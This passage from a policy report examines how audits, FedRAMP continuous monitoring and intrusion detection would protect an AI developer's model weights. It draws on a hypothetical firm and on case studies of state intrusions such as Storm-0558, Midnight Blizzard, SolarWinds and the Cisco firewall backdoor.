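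If the controls had no effect, organisations without the certificate would have to be more than twelve times as likely to claim for unrelated reasons. That seems too large a difference to come from carefulness alone, so the controls probably do help. But the figure is poor evidence of how much they help, because other differences could account for part of the gap. Small British firms can get insurance included with the certificate, and a firm that didn't shop for its policy may be less likely to remember to claim on it. Small firms may also have smaller losses that aren't worth claiming for.

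Insurers can also compare individual controls, because applicants answer detailed questions before buying a policy. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan matched these answers with later claims. Companies that hardened their systems, by switching off unneeded features and tightening settings, were five to six times less likely to suffer an incident than those that didn't. Companies that patched serious vulnerabilities within seven days had about half the risk. Multifactor authentication was associated with a much smaller reduction, and the broker suggests that it works well only if it covers every important system and every route in.

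The applicants described their own controls, and a company with one good control usually has others, so these numbers don't isolate the effect of each. The result for multifactor authentication is still instructive, because a company that requires a hardware key almost everywhere can truthfully say that it uses multifactor authentication, but an intruder will look for the places that don't require one.

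Hospitals provide better evidence. American law requires them to report large breaches of patient data whether or not they are insured, and researchers know a good deal about each hospital. Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, studied hospitals that had attested to the government that they met its standards for electronic health records, which included a security risk analysis. They matched these hospitals with similar ones that had not attested, then compared how breaches changed over time in each group. This removes the effect of any constant difference between the groups, such as one group always having been more careful.

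The results were mixed:

| Type of breach | After attestation |
|---|---|
| By outsiders | Fewer at first, but no further improvement the next year |
| Accidental, by staff | More at first, then fewer in the longer run |
| Malicious, by staff | No link found |

The early increase in accidental breaches may have come from staff learning unfamiliar systems, or from hospitals noticing mistakes they used to overlook. The lack of any link with malicious insiders fits the case of the bribed manager at Larkfield. These hospitals mostly attested to their own compliance, so an outside audit might have achieved more.

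Angst, Block and colleagues (2017), in *When Do IT Security Investments Matter?*, followed more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches from 2005 to 2013. They distinguished hospitals that built security technology into daily work from those that adopted it symbolically, largely to look respectable. Buying more security technology did not by itself reduce breaches, and the technology was less effective at the symbolic adopters. The researchers identified these hospitals from characteristics such as size, age and ownership, not by observing staff at work. If they are right, two organisations could show an auditor the same product, installed and running, and get quite different protection from it.

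Evidence about the certificates that AI developers usually show is thinner. HITRUST, a health-care certifier, reports that 0.59 per cent of its certified environments had a breach in 2024. Without a matching group of uncertified environments, nobody can tell how much certification affected that rate. HITRUST also sells the certificate and depends on its customers to report their breaches.

A good study of SOC 2 would face three obstacles. The reports are confidential, so researchers would struggle to learn which firms had exceptions. Each report covers one system, while news of a breach usually names only the company. And a firm with better monitoring discovers a larger share of its own breaches. Suppose 4 per cent of audited firms are breached and three-quarters of those notice, while 5 per cent of unaudited firms are breached and half of those notice. The audited firms would report a rate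 of 3 per cent and the others 2.5 per cent, so the safer group would look worse. Researchers studying ISO 27001 could more easily find out which firms are certified, but they would face the other obstacles. In 2025, RAND could not say which security regimes produce the best security.

Individual breaches can't show whether audited firms are breached less. Rahaman and colleagues note that the retailer Target lost data on 40 million payment cards in 2013 although it was marked as compliant with the card standard. Critics of audits often cite such cases, which prove that a compliant company can be breached. But judging whether audits help also requires knowing how many compliant companies were not breached and how the non-compliant ones fared. Regulators could get a much better answer by choosing at random which firms to audit first, then comparing breaches at audited and unaudited firms before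 auditing the rest.

### Common criminals and state attackers

Common criminals attack many firms, and a ransomware victim knows it has been breached and will probably tell its insurer, so these breaches show up in statistics. The studies agree reasonably well that firms with basic controls suffer fewer of them, especially if the controls cover the whole firm. An audit that makes a firm adopt these controls, or keeps it from letting them lapse, therefore probably reduces its risk from RAND's OC1 and OC2 attackers. It remains uncertain how much of the difference is due to the audit and how much to the kind of firm that commissions one.

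Certified firms' breach rates may also fall partly because criminals move on to easier targets. A thief who will take any company's money may skip a firm with prompt updates and multifactor authentication and rob a less protected one. An intelligence service that wants one developer's model weights can't get them from another company, so it has a reason to keep trying. Even a perfectly measured reduction in insurance claims wouldn't apply to an attacker who has already chosen a target.

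State espionage also leads to far fewer insurance claims, however often it happens. Someone who copies a file doesn't remove the original, so the developer can carry on as before and may never learn of the theft. If it does learn, it may have no insured loss to claim. Since 2023, the insurance market Lloyd's of London has also required insurers to exclude certain state-backed attacks from standalone cyber policies.

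There are also too few targets for a comparison. Suppose that twenty AI developers in the world have weights worth a major state operation, and that ten of them have clean audits. Over several years, states steal the weights of three, all unaudited, and every theft comes to light. This looks like a triumph for auditing. But if audits made no difference and the three victims were chosen at random, all three would be unaudited about 11 per cent of the time:

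C(10, 3) ÷ C(20, 3) = 120/1,140 ≈ 0.11

Most researchers wouldn't accept that as proof, because the audited developers might be richer and better defended for other reasons, and some thefts would stay secret. If nobody knew of any thefts, all twenty developers might have kept their weights safe, or some thefts might have gone undetected.

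## How FedRAMP's continuous monitoring works and what each signal can see

By the time Larkfield's next SOC 2 report arrives, its customers' newest evidence is fourteen months old. FedRAMP makes cloud providers keep producing evidence after they pass their first assessment, so agencies don't have to wait that long. The older of FedRAMP's two versions, Rev5, is named after the fifth revision of the US government's catalogue of security controls and still covers most certified services. The newer version, 20x, began in 2025, relies on automated checks and will replace Rev5.

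### The Rev5 process

Suppose Larkfield offers its model to a federal agency under Rev5. It draws an authorisation boundary around the machines, software and processes that deliver the service, and documents how each required control works inside it. An accredited assessor tests the controls, and an agency official decides whether to accept the remaining risk. If the official accepts it, Larkfield begins the monthly routine described in FedRAMP's *Continuous Monitoring Playbook* (2025).

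Each month, Larkfield uses an automated tool to list every machine inside the boundary, then uses a vulnerability scanner to check their operating systems, web applications and databases for published flaws. At the Moderate and High levels, the scanner must log in to the machines wherever possible so that it can find flaws that aren't visible from outside. Larkfield also has to supply evidence that the scanner still has the settings the assessor approved, so it can't quietly switch off checks it expects to fail.

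If Larkfield runs 1,000 servers built from one standard image, it can scan a random sample instead of every server, provided the assessor and the agency approve. Sampling works well for finding a flaw that all the servers share, but a small sample would probably miss a single server that an intruder had altered. FedRAMP recommends scanning every component that outsiders can reach.

Larkfield enters each flaw on a list called a Plan of Action and Milestones, which the agency's official reviews monthly. Cloudaware's *RA-5 Vulnerability Monitoring and Scanning (L)(M)(H)* reproduces the requirement, which gives providers 30 days from discovery to deal with a high-risk flaw, 90 for a moderate one and 180 for a low one. If someone published a high-risk flaw the day after a scan, Larkfield could take a month to find it and another month to fix it. Two months is shorter than VulnCheck's median time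 to exploitation, but far too slow for flaws that attackers use on or before the day of publication.

An independent assessor returns every year but retests only some of the controls. These include a core set that FedRAMP selects, any controls affected by changes, and any that nobody has assessed in the past three years. A control outside the core set could therefore go three years without an independent test. The assessor also checks that Larkfield fixed the flaws it removed from its list.

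If the service's level requires them, the process also includes penetration tests and red-team exercises, in which a hired group attacks the organisation as a real adversary would. If an assessor examined a major change earlier in the year, Larkfield may reuse some of those results in the yearly assessment, but not the results of scans or penetration tests.

### Why FedRAMP is replacing it

FedRAMP itself criticizes this routine in *What's Changing in 2026*, which says the term "continuous monitoring" has "unfortunately become synonymous" with vulnerability scans for most of the people involved. FedRAMP also replaced the Plan of Action and Milestones with a list of accepted weaknesses, because providers mostly used the plan to accept weaknesses for long periods.

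FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) adds that the earlier guidance generally covered only the kind of flaw that gets a public catalogue number. If an engineer accidentally opens a storage server to the internet, that mistake gets no such number, although an attacker may find it easier to exploit than a software flaw.

In June 2026, CISA ordered agencies to prioritise flaws that are publicly exposed or that attackers already exploit. In response, FedRAMP (2026) called monthly scanning "insufficient" and brought its new vulnerability rules forward by about six months.

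### Key Security Indicators and persistent validation

Under 20x, a provider must demonstrate a set of Key Security Indicators. Each describes a security capability, such as strong authentication, and the provider decides how to achieve it. The provider must also check repeatedly that the capability still works, which FedRAMP calls persistent validation.

At Larkfield, a program could check the weights cluster for accounts that can log in without a hardware key. There should be none. If an administrator has exempted an engineer who lost her key, the program will find her account. FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, written for the 20x pilot, requires Larkfield to treat the exemption as a vulnerability, and to do the same if the program stops running.

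Providers must run these checks at least once every three days for Class C services (formerly Moderate) and once every seven days for Class B (formerly Low). They must check anything that software can't, such as a manual procedure, every three months. Under the new rules, providers of Rev5 services in Class C and above must check their machines monthly.

The assessor's job also changes. In the pilot, assessors had to examine whether the provider's checks worked, whether anything could corrupt them and whether they covered every resource on the provider's list. They could not rely on screenshots or other static output, except to judge the process that produced it. They reported a finding for each indicator but gave no overall recommendation, because FedRAMP makes the decision. Providers had to pass on the assessor's results unchanged. A lenient assessor can still do harm, but a government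 reviewer sees the findings and can ask about them.

Providers submit much of this material as structured data instead of Word and Excel files. An agency can then use its own software to compare this quarter's results with last quarter's, which is hard to do with a long written report.

Persistent validation shares a weakness with SOC 2 because both let the provider define success. The assessor checks whether the provider's processes consistently produce the security outcome the provider documented. If Larkfield documented that every login requires a hardware key, its program would confirm this every three days, even while an intruder was using a stolen session token. To catch that, Larkfield would have to set a goal about stolen sessions and find a way to test it.

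The Phase 2 pilot, which tried the method at the Moderate level, ran from 18 November 2025 to the end of March 2026. FedRAMP (2026) received 14 qualifying submissions. It authorised the first group, limited to three participants, on 6 March, and six more providers by 27 April. Officials concluded that providers could build automated checks into their existing tools. Assessors valued the collaboration but were unsure how deeply and widely to test. The pilot was open only to prioritised AI services, certain compliance tools and providers that had passed the first phase, so it showed that capable firms can work this way, but it was too small and short to show whether those firms suffer fewer break-ins.

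### When the new rules bind

FedRAMP launched the Consolidated Rules for 2026 on 24 June. They cover both 20x and Rev5, so a provider that stays on Rev5 for now must also change how it monitors its service. The main dates come from FedRAMP's *Important Deadlines* and its notice on the vulnerability rules.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 4 July 2026 | The rules take effect, and new 20x applicants must follow those that apply to them |
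| 7 December 2026 | The vulnerability rules bind all certified services, with a grace period until 7 March 2027 |
| 1 January 2027 | Most of the remaining rules become mandatory, with further grace periods |
| 11 June 2027 | FedRAMP stops accepting new Rev5 applications |
| 1 February 2028 | The last grace periods end, and services that don't follow the rules lose their certification |

Existing Rev5 certifications will remain active until at least 31 December 2028. FedRAMP announced the first full certification at Class C under 20x, the newer path, on 2 November 2026. In October it was still consulting on a 20x pilot for Class D, the successor to High.

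The vulnerability rules replace the 30-, 90- and 180-day deadlines with ones based on judgements of how badly a flaw could harm agencies, whether an attacker can reach it from the internet, and whether exploitation is likely. A Class C provider should reduce the danger from the worst reachable, exploitable flaws within two days of evaluating them, and a Class D provider within 12 hours. These deadlines are recommendations, since FedRAMP writes "should" here and "must" elsewhere. For flaws that are unlikely to be exploited, a Class C provider has between 16 and 192 days.

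This is a sensible way to use limited staff, because most attackers go for easy flaws. It gives less assurance against state hackers, because the provider makes all three judgements, and a team with a year to work may find a way to use a flaw that the provider considered impractical to exploit.

### What each signal shows

Monitoring produces several kinds of signal. In the table, "log coverage" means the share of systems that record events such as logins and file transfers. The intervals are for Class C services unless otherwise noted.

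| Signal | What it shows | How often | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan results | Known flaws in software | Rev5's older process: monthly. New rules: every 3 days for samples of similar machines, 14 days for systems whose settings tend to change, monthly for the rest | Unknown flaws; a thief with a valid password; a dishonest employee; malicious code in a supplier's official update |
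| Configuration checks | Settings that differ from what the provider intended | 20x: every 3 days. Rev5 under the new rules: monthly | Unknown flaws behind correct settings; a stolen session; an insider's misuse of access he is allowed to have; a tampered update that leaves the settings alone |
| Log coverage | Which systems keep a record of events | Logs record events as they happen; the provider checks that logging is on as often as it checks other settings | Whether a recorded event was hostile. Thieves with valid credentials and insiders leave ordinary entries, while an unknown flaw or tampered software may leave none |
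| Incident reports | Intrusions that the provider has noticed and judged reportable | Within 15 minutes to one business day, depending on the service's class and the severity | Any intrusion that the provider hasn't noticed, whichever way the attacker got in |

The scanning intervals under the new rules are also recommendations, whereas the configuration checks are mandatory.

Tampered updates are especially hard for a scanner to detect. Suppose an intelligence service breaks into a company that makes network software and adds a backdoor to the next release. Larkfield installs the release promptly, as its controls require. The scanner compares the version number with its catalogue and reports that the software is up to date. A customer reading the monthly results would see an improvement, even though installing the release gave the attacker access.

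The signals can still reveal what an intruder does after entering through an unknown flaw. He might add an account, open a firewall port or turn off logging on one machine. If the change is still there at the next check, Larkfield has a chance to notice it. A careful intruder will therefore change as little as possible and use existing accounts. An intruder with an administrator's powers might alter the checks themselves, so it matters that assessors examine the integrity of those checks.

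Logs are the best of these signals for detecting stolen credentials and dishonest insiders, but only if somebody analyses them. A check on log coverage would confirm that the cluster recorded a suspicious download, but not that anyone noticed it.

FedRAMP's definition of vulnerability detection now extends well beyond these four signals to include penetration testing, threat intelligence, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and supply-chain monitoring. In October 2026, FedRAMP linked the Class C rule to the government's controls on reviewing logs, penetration testing and red-team exercises. But the provider must use "appropriate techniques such as" those on the list, so two providers can follow the same rule with very different amounts of effort.

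### Finding drift within days

The clearest gain from 20x is that providers find drift, a system's gradual departure from its intended settings, sooner. If an error begins at a random time and lasts until someone finds it, checking every three days will find it after a day and a half on average. Checking quarterly would take about 45 days, and checking yearly about six months.

Beyond the minimum, FedRAMP recommends automatic detection on samples of new or significantly changed resources, which could reveal a mistake within hours of the change. The checks also run all year, so a provider can't choose a convenient three-month window.

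This helps against the many attackers who search the internet for carelessly exposed systems. If Larkfield closes an open database after two days instead of two months, far fewer of them will find it. A check every three days will still usually miss a change that lasts only an hour.

### Whether anyone answers the emergency email

Monitoring also depends on people responding to alerts. In September 2025, FedRAMP sent providers an urgent message about an emergency order from CISA, and many never received it. FedRAMP found that a significant number had let their contact details lapse or hidden them behind customer portals, even though their services were certified and they were supposed to report on their security regularly.

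FedRAMP responded by requiring every provider to maintain a security inbox, which it tests each quarter. In the first test, on 9 March 2026, it wrote to all 635 listed services. FedRAMP's *Testing Readiness* (2026) reports that 80 per cent answered, 93 per cent of them by the deadline, so about a quarter of all services answered late or not at all. Among High services, which handle the most sensitive data, 12 per cent didn't answer.

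The July test was the first after the grace period ended, so providers that failed could lose their certification. Of the services tested, 652 (99 per cent) answered and ten did not, including one from Forcepoint, a security company. FedRAMP had emailed the ten repeatedly and asked their agency customers for help before naming them in public (FedRAMP, 2026).

The improvement from 80 to 99 per cent suggests that providers respond to a simple requirement when failure has consequences. The test is unusual among compliance checks because FedRAMP observed the response directly instead of asking whether a procedure existed. But it measures only whether someone reads the mail, so a provider could answer within minutes and still need months to discover an intruder.

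### What lies inside the boundary of an AI service

All these signals come from inside the boundary, so a developer's certificate is evidence about the security of its model weights only if the systems that hold them are inside it. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) requires the provider to include every resource that is likely to handle federal customer data, or likely to affect that data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. Schellman, which also carries out FedRAMP assessments, tells providers that "nothing else has to be in your boundary". In an early draft of the rule, FedRAMP proposed excluding other resources from the assessment, so that providers wouldn't waste effort on systems that don't matter to agencies.

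OpenAI (2026), for example, announced in April that it had obtained a 20x Moderate authorisation, when that path was still a pilot. The authorisation covers ChatGPT Enterprise and the API Platform. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP*, agencies use separate versions of these products, with fewer features and their own address for API requests. OpenAI gives agencies the exact scope through its trust portal, but it didn't say in its public announcement whether the authorisation covers any training or research system.

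The rule itself doesn't mention training systems, so the answer has to come from what each system does. For Larkfield, it would probably look like this:

| System | Inside the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Servers that run the model for agencies, including their copy of the weights | Yes, because they handle agencies' prompts and the answers |
| Staff login system | Yes, if an intruder could use it to reach those servers |
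| Training cluster that uses federal customer data | Yes, because it handles that data |
| Training cluster that uses no federal data | Not necessarily |
| Research network with spare copies of the weights | Probably not, if it is separate from the service |

There is a reasonable argument for including the training cluster even when it holds no federal data. Someone who tampered with the model during training might make it give an agency false answers or insert errors into documents it edits. If FedRAMP accepted that such tampering would likely affect the integrity of agencies' data, the cluster would belong in scope. But the risk of theft gives no reason to include the cluster, because a thief who only copies the weights leaves the agencies' data unchanged.

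Inside the boundary, providers also rate flaws by their potential harm to agencies. A flaw that exposed the model's weights but no agency data could receive the lowest rating. FedRAMP sets no deadline for repairing flaws with that rating and leaves the repair to the provider's judgement. In practice, a flaw that exposes the weights often exposes agency data too, because someone who breaks into a server that runs the model can probably also read the prompts.

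Larkfield could also make its weights a much more attractive target, without changing the boundary, by adding a new model. The Rev5 playbook treats adding a model to an approved AI service as an "adaptive" change, as long as federal customer data doesn't reach any new service. Rev5 required an agency's approval for such changes. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, the Consolidated Rules only require a provider to notify FedRAMP and the agencies within ten business days of finishing one. This makes sense for agencies that want the newest model quickly, and the new model may pose no extra risk to their data. But a foreign government might want the new weights much more than the old ones, and nobody has to reconsider which attackers the service should withstand.

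FedRAMP might never learn of a theft from the research network. Providers must report incidents that affect, or are likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Until the new rules, they also had to report a "potential" loss. If a foreign intelligence service copied Larkfield's weights from a research server that held no agency data and gave no access to any, Larkfield could discover the theft, not tell FedRAMP, and still truthfully attest in its next quarterly report that no reportable incident had occurred.

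## State intrusions into authorised cloud services: would monitoring have caught them?

Most of FedRAMP's signals describe the state of a system's controls, such as whether a setting is correct or a patch is in place. Checking these can be called control monitoring, but security teams also use "monitoring" to mean intrusion detection, which is watching what people and programs do on a system and investigating anything unusual. At Larkfield, control monitoring would find an account that can log in without a hardware key, while intrusion detection might flag an engineer's account that had logged in properly with its key but was reading files she had never opened before.

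Control monitoring checks the logs that intrusion detection relies on, so the two overlap. But they performed very differently in four intrusions by state-backed groups.

### The stolen signing key, 2023

In May and June 2023, a Chinese espionage group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 read the email of the US commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and hundreds of other people. The group took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the Cyber Safety Review Board, gives the fullest account. The Board was a panel of officials and industry experts that the US government set up to study major incidents. The investigative newsroom ProPublica reports that the hackers got into GCC, the cheaper version of Microsoft's government cloud, which FedRAMP had authorised for information of "moderate" impact.

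When someone logs in to Microsoft's email service, the login system issues a session token signed with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can make tokens for other people without knowing their passwords. Storm-0558 had stolen a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for consumer accounts. Tokens signed with that key should not have worked on government mailboxes, but the software that checked tokens had a flaw and accepted them. The group could therefore open essentially any mailbox on the service.

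A vulnerability scanner would have missed the flaw because nobody had published it, but a check on the age of signing keys would have flagged the 2016 key. Microsoft had planned to retire that key in March 2021. But it replaced consumer keys by hand, and it stopped that year after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys. The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the key would not have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept replacing keys.

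But someone would have had to think of that check first. The Board found that the government's compliance requirements did not consistently include sound management of signing keys. The consumer login system was also not supposed to control access to government mail, so an assessor of the government service might have had no reason to examine the consumer system's keys.

The State Department discovered the intrusion. On 15 June its security staff noticed odd access to its mail, and the next day they received several alerts from a rule they had written, called "Big Yellow Taxi". The rule used a log of mailbox access. State had worked out which applications normally opened its mailboxes, and the rule raised an alert when the pattern changed. The forged tokens passed Microsoft's checks, but the attackers still had to open the emails. CISA later imitated the theft and concluded that the attackers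 could not have avoided leaving entries in that log.

The earliest access that State reported to the FBI was on 13 June, so its staff noticed within two days. The group's first known access to any victim's mail was on 15 May, but it may have started earlier, because the logs usually covered only the previous 30 days.

Few other victims could have detected the intrusion as State did. State could see the log only because it had bought a more expensive licence. The Commerce Department had not, and Microsoft could not supply the missing entries afterwards because it had never collected them. Microsoft first told Commerce that the data theft happened on 21 June, but logs it later provided showed access from 6 June.

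State's analysts also had to take the alert seriously, even though the rule had given false alarms before and the activity could have been normal. Suppose such a rule gives one false alarm a week for three years and then detects a real intrusion. An analyst who dismissed every alert would be right 156 times out of 157 but would miss the intrusion.

The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that FedRAMP require providers to give customers these logs at no extra cost. It also described designs that would have depended less on an analyst noticing the intrusion. Google, for example, records many of the tokens it issues in a database, so it can reject a forged token even if the signature is valid.

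### How GCC High got its authorisation

After the theft, the White House asked FedRAMP for a briefing on GCC. FedRAMP was then three years into its review of GCC High, Microsoft's cloud for more sensitive government data. In March 2026, ProPublica published an investigation of that review, based on internal documents and interviews.

FedRAMP's reviewers had asked for diagrams showing where GCC High encrypts data as it moves between servers. After 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, the reviewers still didn't have the diagrams, and FedRAMP ended the review in October 2023. A new director restarted it in 2024. The new team got through only two of the product's many services and found fundamental problems, including in how Microsoft scanned for and fixed vulnerabilities. The team reported "a lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

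FedRAMP authorised GCC High anyway, on 26 December 2024. The Justice Department had approved the product for its own use in 2020 and other agencies had followed, so the reviewers thought a refusal would disrupt them all. FedRAMP attached conditions and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks.

Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation and FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams. A former reviewer told ProPublica that two assessment firms, Coalfire and Kratos, had privately admitted they could not get the information they needed from Microsoft, which was paying them. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it could not fully vet.

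The investigation shows a limit of control monitoring, which compares a system with a description of how it should be. If nobody outside Microsoft knows where the data travels unencrypted, a monthly report can be accurate about every component it covers and still omit the one that puts the data at risk. The investigation describes no theft of data from GCC High, so it doesn't show that the product is insecure.

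FedRAMP also has few people to read such reports. It has about two dozen employees, according to ProPublica, or roughly one for every 26 of the 635 services it listed that March. Agencies are supposed to review the evidence themselves, but many lack the staff. The General Services Administration, FedRAMP's parent agency, told ProPublica that FedRAMP's role is "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide.

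### Microsoft's corporate email, 2023–24

In late November 2023, a group called Midnight Blizzard broke into Microsoft's corporate email. The US and British governments identify the group as Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft (2024) says its security team detected the attack on 12 January 2024, six or seven weeks later.

Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation-state attack* (2024) describes how the group got in. The group tried common passwords on a small number of accounts, slowly enough to avoid being blocked, and routed the attempts through ordinary home internet connections. One password worked on an old test account that had no multifactor authentication. The group then used that account to take over an old test application with extensive access to Microsoft's corporate systems, and used the application to give its own applications access to mailboxes.

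Control monitoring could have found the weaknesses behind this attack before it happened. A program that lists accounts without multifactor authentication would have found the test account, and a review of applications' permissions would have found the test application, provided both checks covered the test system. The case also shows that basic controls matter against states, because even a leading intelligence service may start by guessing a password. If that had failed, the group could have tried something harder.

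FedRAMP's monitoring probably didn't cover the test account, because Microsoft said the targets were its own corporate systems and that it had no evidence of access to customers' environments. But CISA's *ED 24-02*, an emergency order from April 2024, states that the group stole agencies' correspondence with Microsoft and was using login details from stolen emails to try to enter customers' systems.

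Microsoft identified the attack in its logs by reviewing how applications were using mailboxes and comparing this with what it knew of the group's habits. Microsoft took longer to learn how far the group had got. In January it had no evidence that the group had accessed its source code, but in March it disclosed that the group had reached some source code repositories and internal systems.

### SolarWinds, 2020

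In 2020, Russian state hackers hid a backdoor in updates to SolarWinds' Orion network management software. Scanners report software with this kind of tampered update as up to date. Orion ran on customers' own networks, so it was not a cloud service that FedRAMP would authorise.

The hackers moved through federal systems for much of the year, according to ProPublica. They exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product that one of the company's engineers had repeatedly warned about. Microsoft defends its decision not to fix the weakness, saying it had reviewed the matter several times. A scanner that looks for missing patches couldn't have detected the weakness, because Microsoft had never made a patch for it.

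FireEye, a security firm that used Orion, discovered the operation in December 2020, about nine months after the first tampered updates went out. By then, the hackers had stolen the tools FireEye used to test its clients' defences. One clue was an unfamiliar phone registered to an employee's account as a second login factor. That account would have passed a control check because it had multifactor authentication.

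### The Cisco firewalls, 2025–26

On 25 September 2025, CISA's *ED 25-03* ordered federal agencies to examine their Cisco firewalls, the devices that filter traffic between a network and the internet. An advanced group was using zero-days to take over these devices without logging in, and was altering their start-up memory to keep its access through reboots and upgrades. The malware that Britain's cybersecurity agency, the NCSC, analysed targeted software versions that were fully patched at the time, so a scan for known flaws would have found nothing wrong.

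Control monitoring could check whether an agency had installed the patches Cisco released in September 2025, but installing them didn't remove an intruder who was already on the firewall. In April 2026, CISA (2026) and the NCSC published an analysis of Firestarter, a backdoor CISA had found on a federal agency's firewall. According to CyberScoop's *US, UK agencies warn hackers were hiding on Cisco firewalls*, the attackers installed Firestarter before the agency applied the patches. It stayed on the device, and in March 2026, nearly six months after the initial breach, they used it to reinstall their spying software. An ordinary reboot didn't remove Firestarter, so the owner had to unplug the device.

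Any scan between the patch and the discovery would have shown the firewall as fixed. An auditor could also have correctly recorded that the agency had installed the patches.

One control did work against the group's original method. Secure Boot, a feature of some Cisco models, would detect the altered start-up memory, according to CISA. On one of these models, Firestarter instead changed the list of programs that the device runs when it starts.

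CISA found the backdoor because it noticed suspicious connections through what CyberScoop calls "continuous network monitoring". This is intrusion detection, despite the similarity in name to FedRAMP's "continuous monitoring". A FedRAMP provider could report on its patches and settings every month without doing any intrusion detection.

The infected firewall belonged to an agency, not a cloud provider, but providers use the same devices. FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 25-03* (2025) asked every authorised provider to look for them and upload a response by 2 October. Providers with no affected devices didn't have to reply, and FedRAMP told agencies to assume that any provider that hadn't responded was unaffected. Many providers never received this message, so an agency couldn't tell whether a provider that hadn't responded had checked and found nothing or had never read the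 request. In October, FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 26-01* (2025) again told agencies to assume that providers that hadn't responded were unaffected, this time by flaws in devices made by another company, F5.

FedRAMP had changed its approach by the time Firestarter became public. FedRAMP (2026) required every provider to answer by 29 April, whether or not it had affected devices, and threatened to name those that didn't. Providers with affected devices had to look for signs of an intruder, install the updates and unplug the devices. This was much better than asking about patches alone, but providers still did the searching themselves. Sending CISA copies of their firewalls' memory for analysis was mandatory for agencies but optional for cloud providers.

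### What each kind of monitoring could have caught

| Intrusion | FedRAMP status | Time to discovery | Discovered by | Control check that could have fired | Activity that exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signing key, 2023 | Authorised service | A month after the first known access | State Department | Age of signing keys | Unusual applications opening mailboxes |
| Microsoft's email, 2023–24 | Probably outside any authorised service | Six to seven weeks | Microsoft | Account without multifactor authentication; application with too much access | Applications' use of mailboxes |
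| SolarWinds, 2020 | Not a cloud service | About nine months | FireEye | None for the tampered update | Unfamiliar phone on an employee's account |
| Cisco firewall, 2025–26 | An agency's own device | Probably six months or more | CISA | None before the patch; later checks would have shown the device as fixed | Suspicious network connections |

In all four cases, somebody discovered the intruders through their activity. Control monitoring may still have prevented other intrusions that would not appear in the table, for example when a check found an account without multifactor authentication and an administrator fixed it. The table also omits intrusions that nobody noticed, so the cases don't give a success rate for intrusion detection.

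Control monitoring could have closed the way into Microsoft's email and might have made the 2016 key useless. It could not have detected a new flaw in a firewall or a backdoor in a genuine update. The intruders' activity was visible in every case, but people took between two days and nine months to notice it.

Intrusion detection is also harder to audit. An auditor can confirm that logs exist and that staff close their alerts, as KPMG recommends. But although State and Commerce used the same email service, only State had both the right log and a rule that could detect the intruders. To find out whether a rule would detect a skilled intruder, someone has to imitate one and see whether the alert fires.

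### Can monitoring keep model weights safe?

The 2016 signing key is a useful comparison for model weights because both are secrets that can be copied. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft. In September 2023 it said that the key had probably leaked in a crash dump (a file saved when a program fails), and that Storm-0558 could have reached the file through an engineer's account it had taken over in 2021. Microsoft later acknowledged that it had found no crash dump containing the key. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the group had obtained the key.

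Microsoft learned of the theft only because the thieves used the key on Microsoft's own service, where they left traces. If a government ran Larkfield's stolen model on its own computers, that use would not appear in Larkfield's logs. Microsoft cancelled the key on 24 June 2023, and the group almost immediately went back to phishing for access. Larkfield can't cancel stolen weights, so every copy will keep working.

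Late detection is also worth more to the owner of a mailbox. New emails arrive every day, so a victim who discovers a thief in the fourth week protects the messages of the fifth. A thief who has copied the weights doesn't need to come back until Larkfield trains a better model. Monitoring can therefore prevent the theft only if:

time to detect + time to respond < time to reach the weights + time to copy them

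Suppose the weights take up one terabyte. Copying them over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes a little over two hours. A careful thief might spread the copying over 30 days at about three megabits per second, which would be much harder to notice among a company's ordinary traffic.

State was the fastest of the four discoverers, but the response also took time. Its alerts came three days after the first access it reported to the FBI, and Microsoft cancelled the key eight days after the alerts. In the last days before that, the group opened six more State accounts. A defender who took the same eleven days would stop the slow copy about a third of the way through, which would spoil much of its value, but the fast copy would finish on the first day. If the defender were as slow as the other three discoverers, both copies would finish.

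Larkfield can improve these odds by slowing the copying. If the cluster could send out only 0.3 megabits per second, a terabyte would take about ten months to leave. Larkfield could also set an alert for when any program not on a short approved list reads the weights files, much as State did for its mailboxes. These measures wouldn't help against someone who walks out with a disk or finds a spare copy on a forgotten server.

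Continuous monitoring is well worth having against RAND's OC2 and OC3 attackers. Control monitoring shortens the life of known weaknesses from months to days, and a criminal gang that has to move through several systems to reach the weights gives defenders several chances to notice it. Monitoring also makes a state's work harder, since it would have denied Midnight Blizzard its test account. But it isn't enough to stop states, because the groups in these cases also had zero-days, tampered updates and forged tokens, and most of them were inside for weeks or months before anyone noticed. If Larkfield discovered such a group after the weights had left, it could warn its government and block the same route before training the next model, but it couldn't recover the stolen weights.

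## Testing by attack: red teams, threat-led tests and mock assaults

The State Department learned that its mailbox alert worked when real intruders set it off. An organisation can also test its controls by hiring people to attack it. This comes closer to measuring resistance than an audit does, because it shows whether the testers can reach their target.

### Penetration tests

In an ordinary penetration test, the company and the testers agree on the systems, the dates and the rules. Suppose Larkfield gives two testers two weeks with the software that approves access to the weights cluster. They study how the software behaves, scan it for published flaws, then look by hand for mistakes that scanners can't detect, such as a way to approve one's own request. They exploit each flaw just far enough to prove it's real, rank the flaws by severity and come back later to check the repairs. Larkfield's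 security staff usually know about the test, so the results don't show whether they would notice a real intruder.

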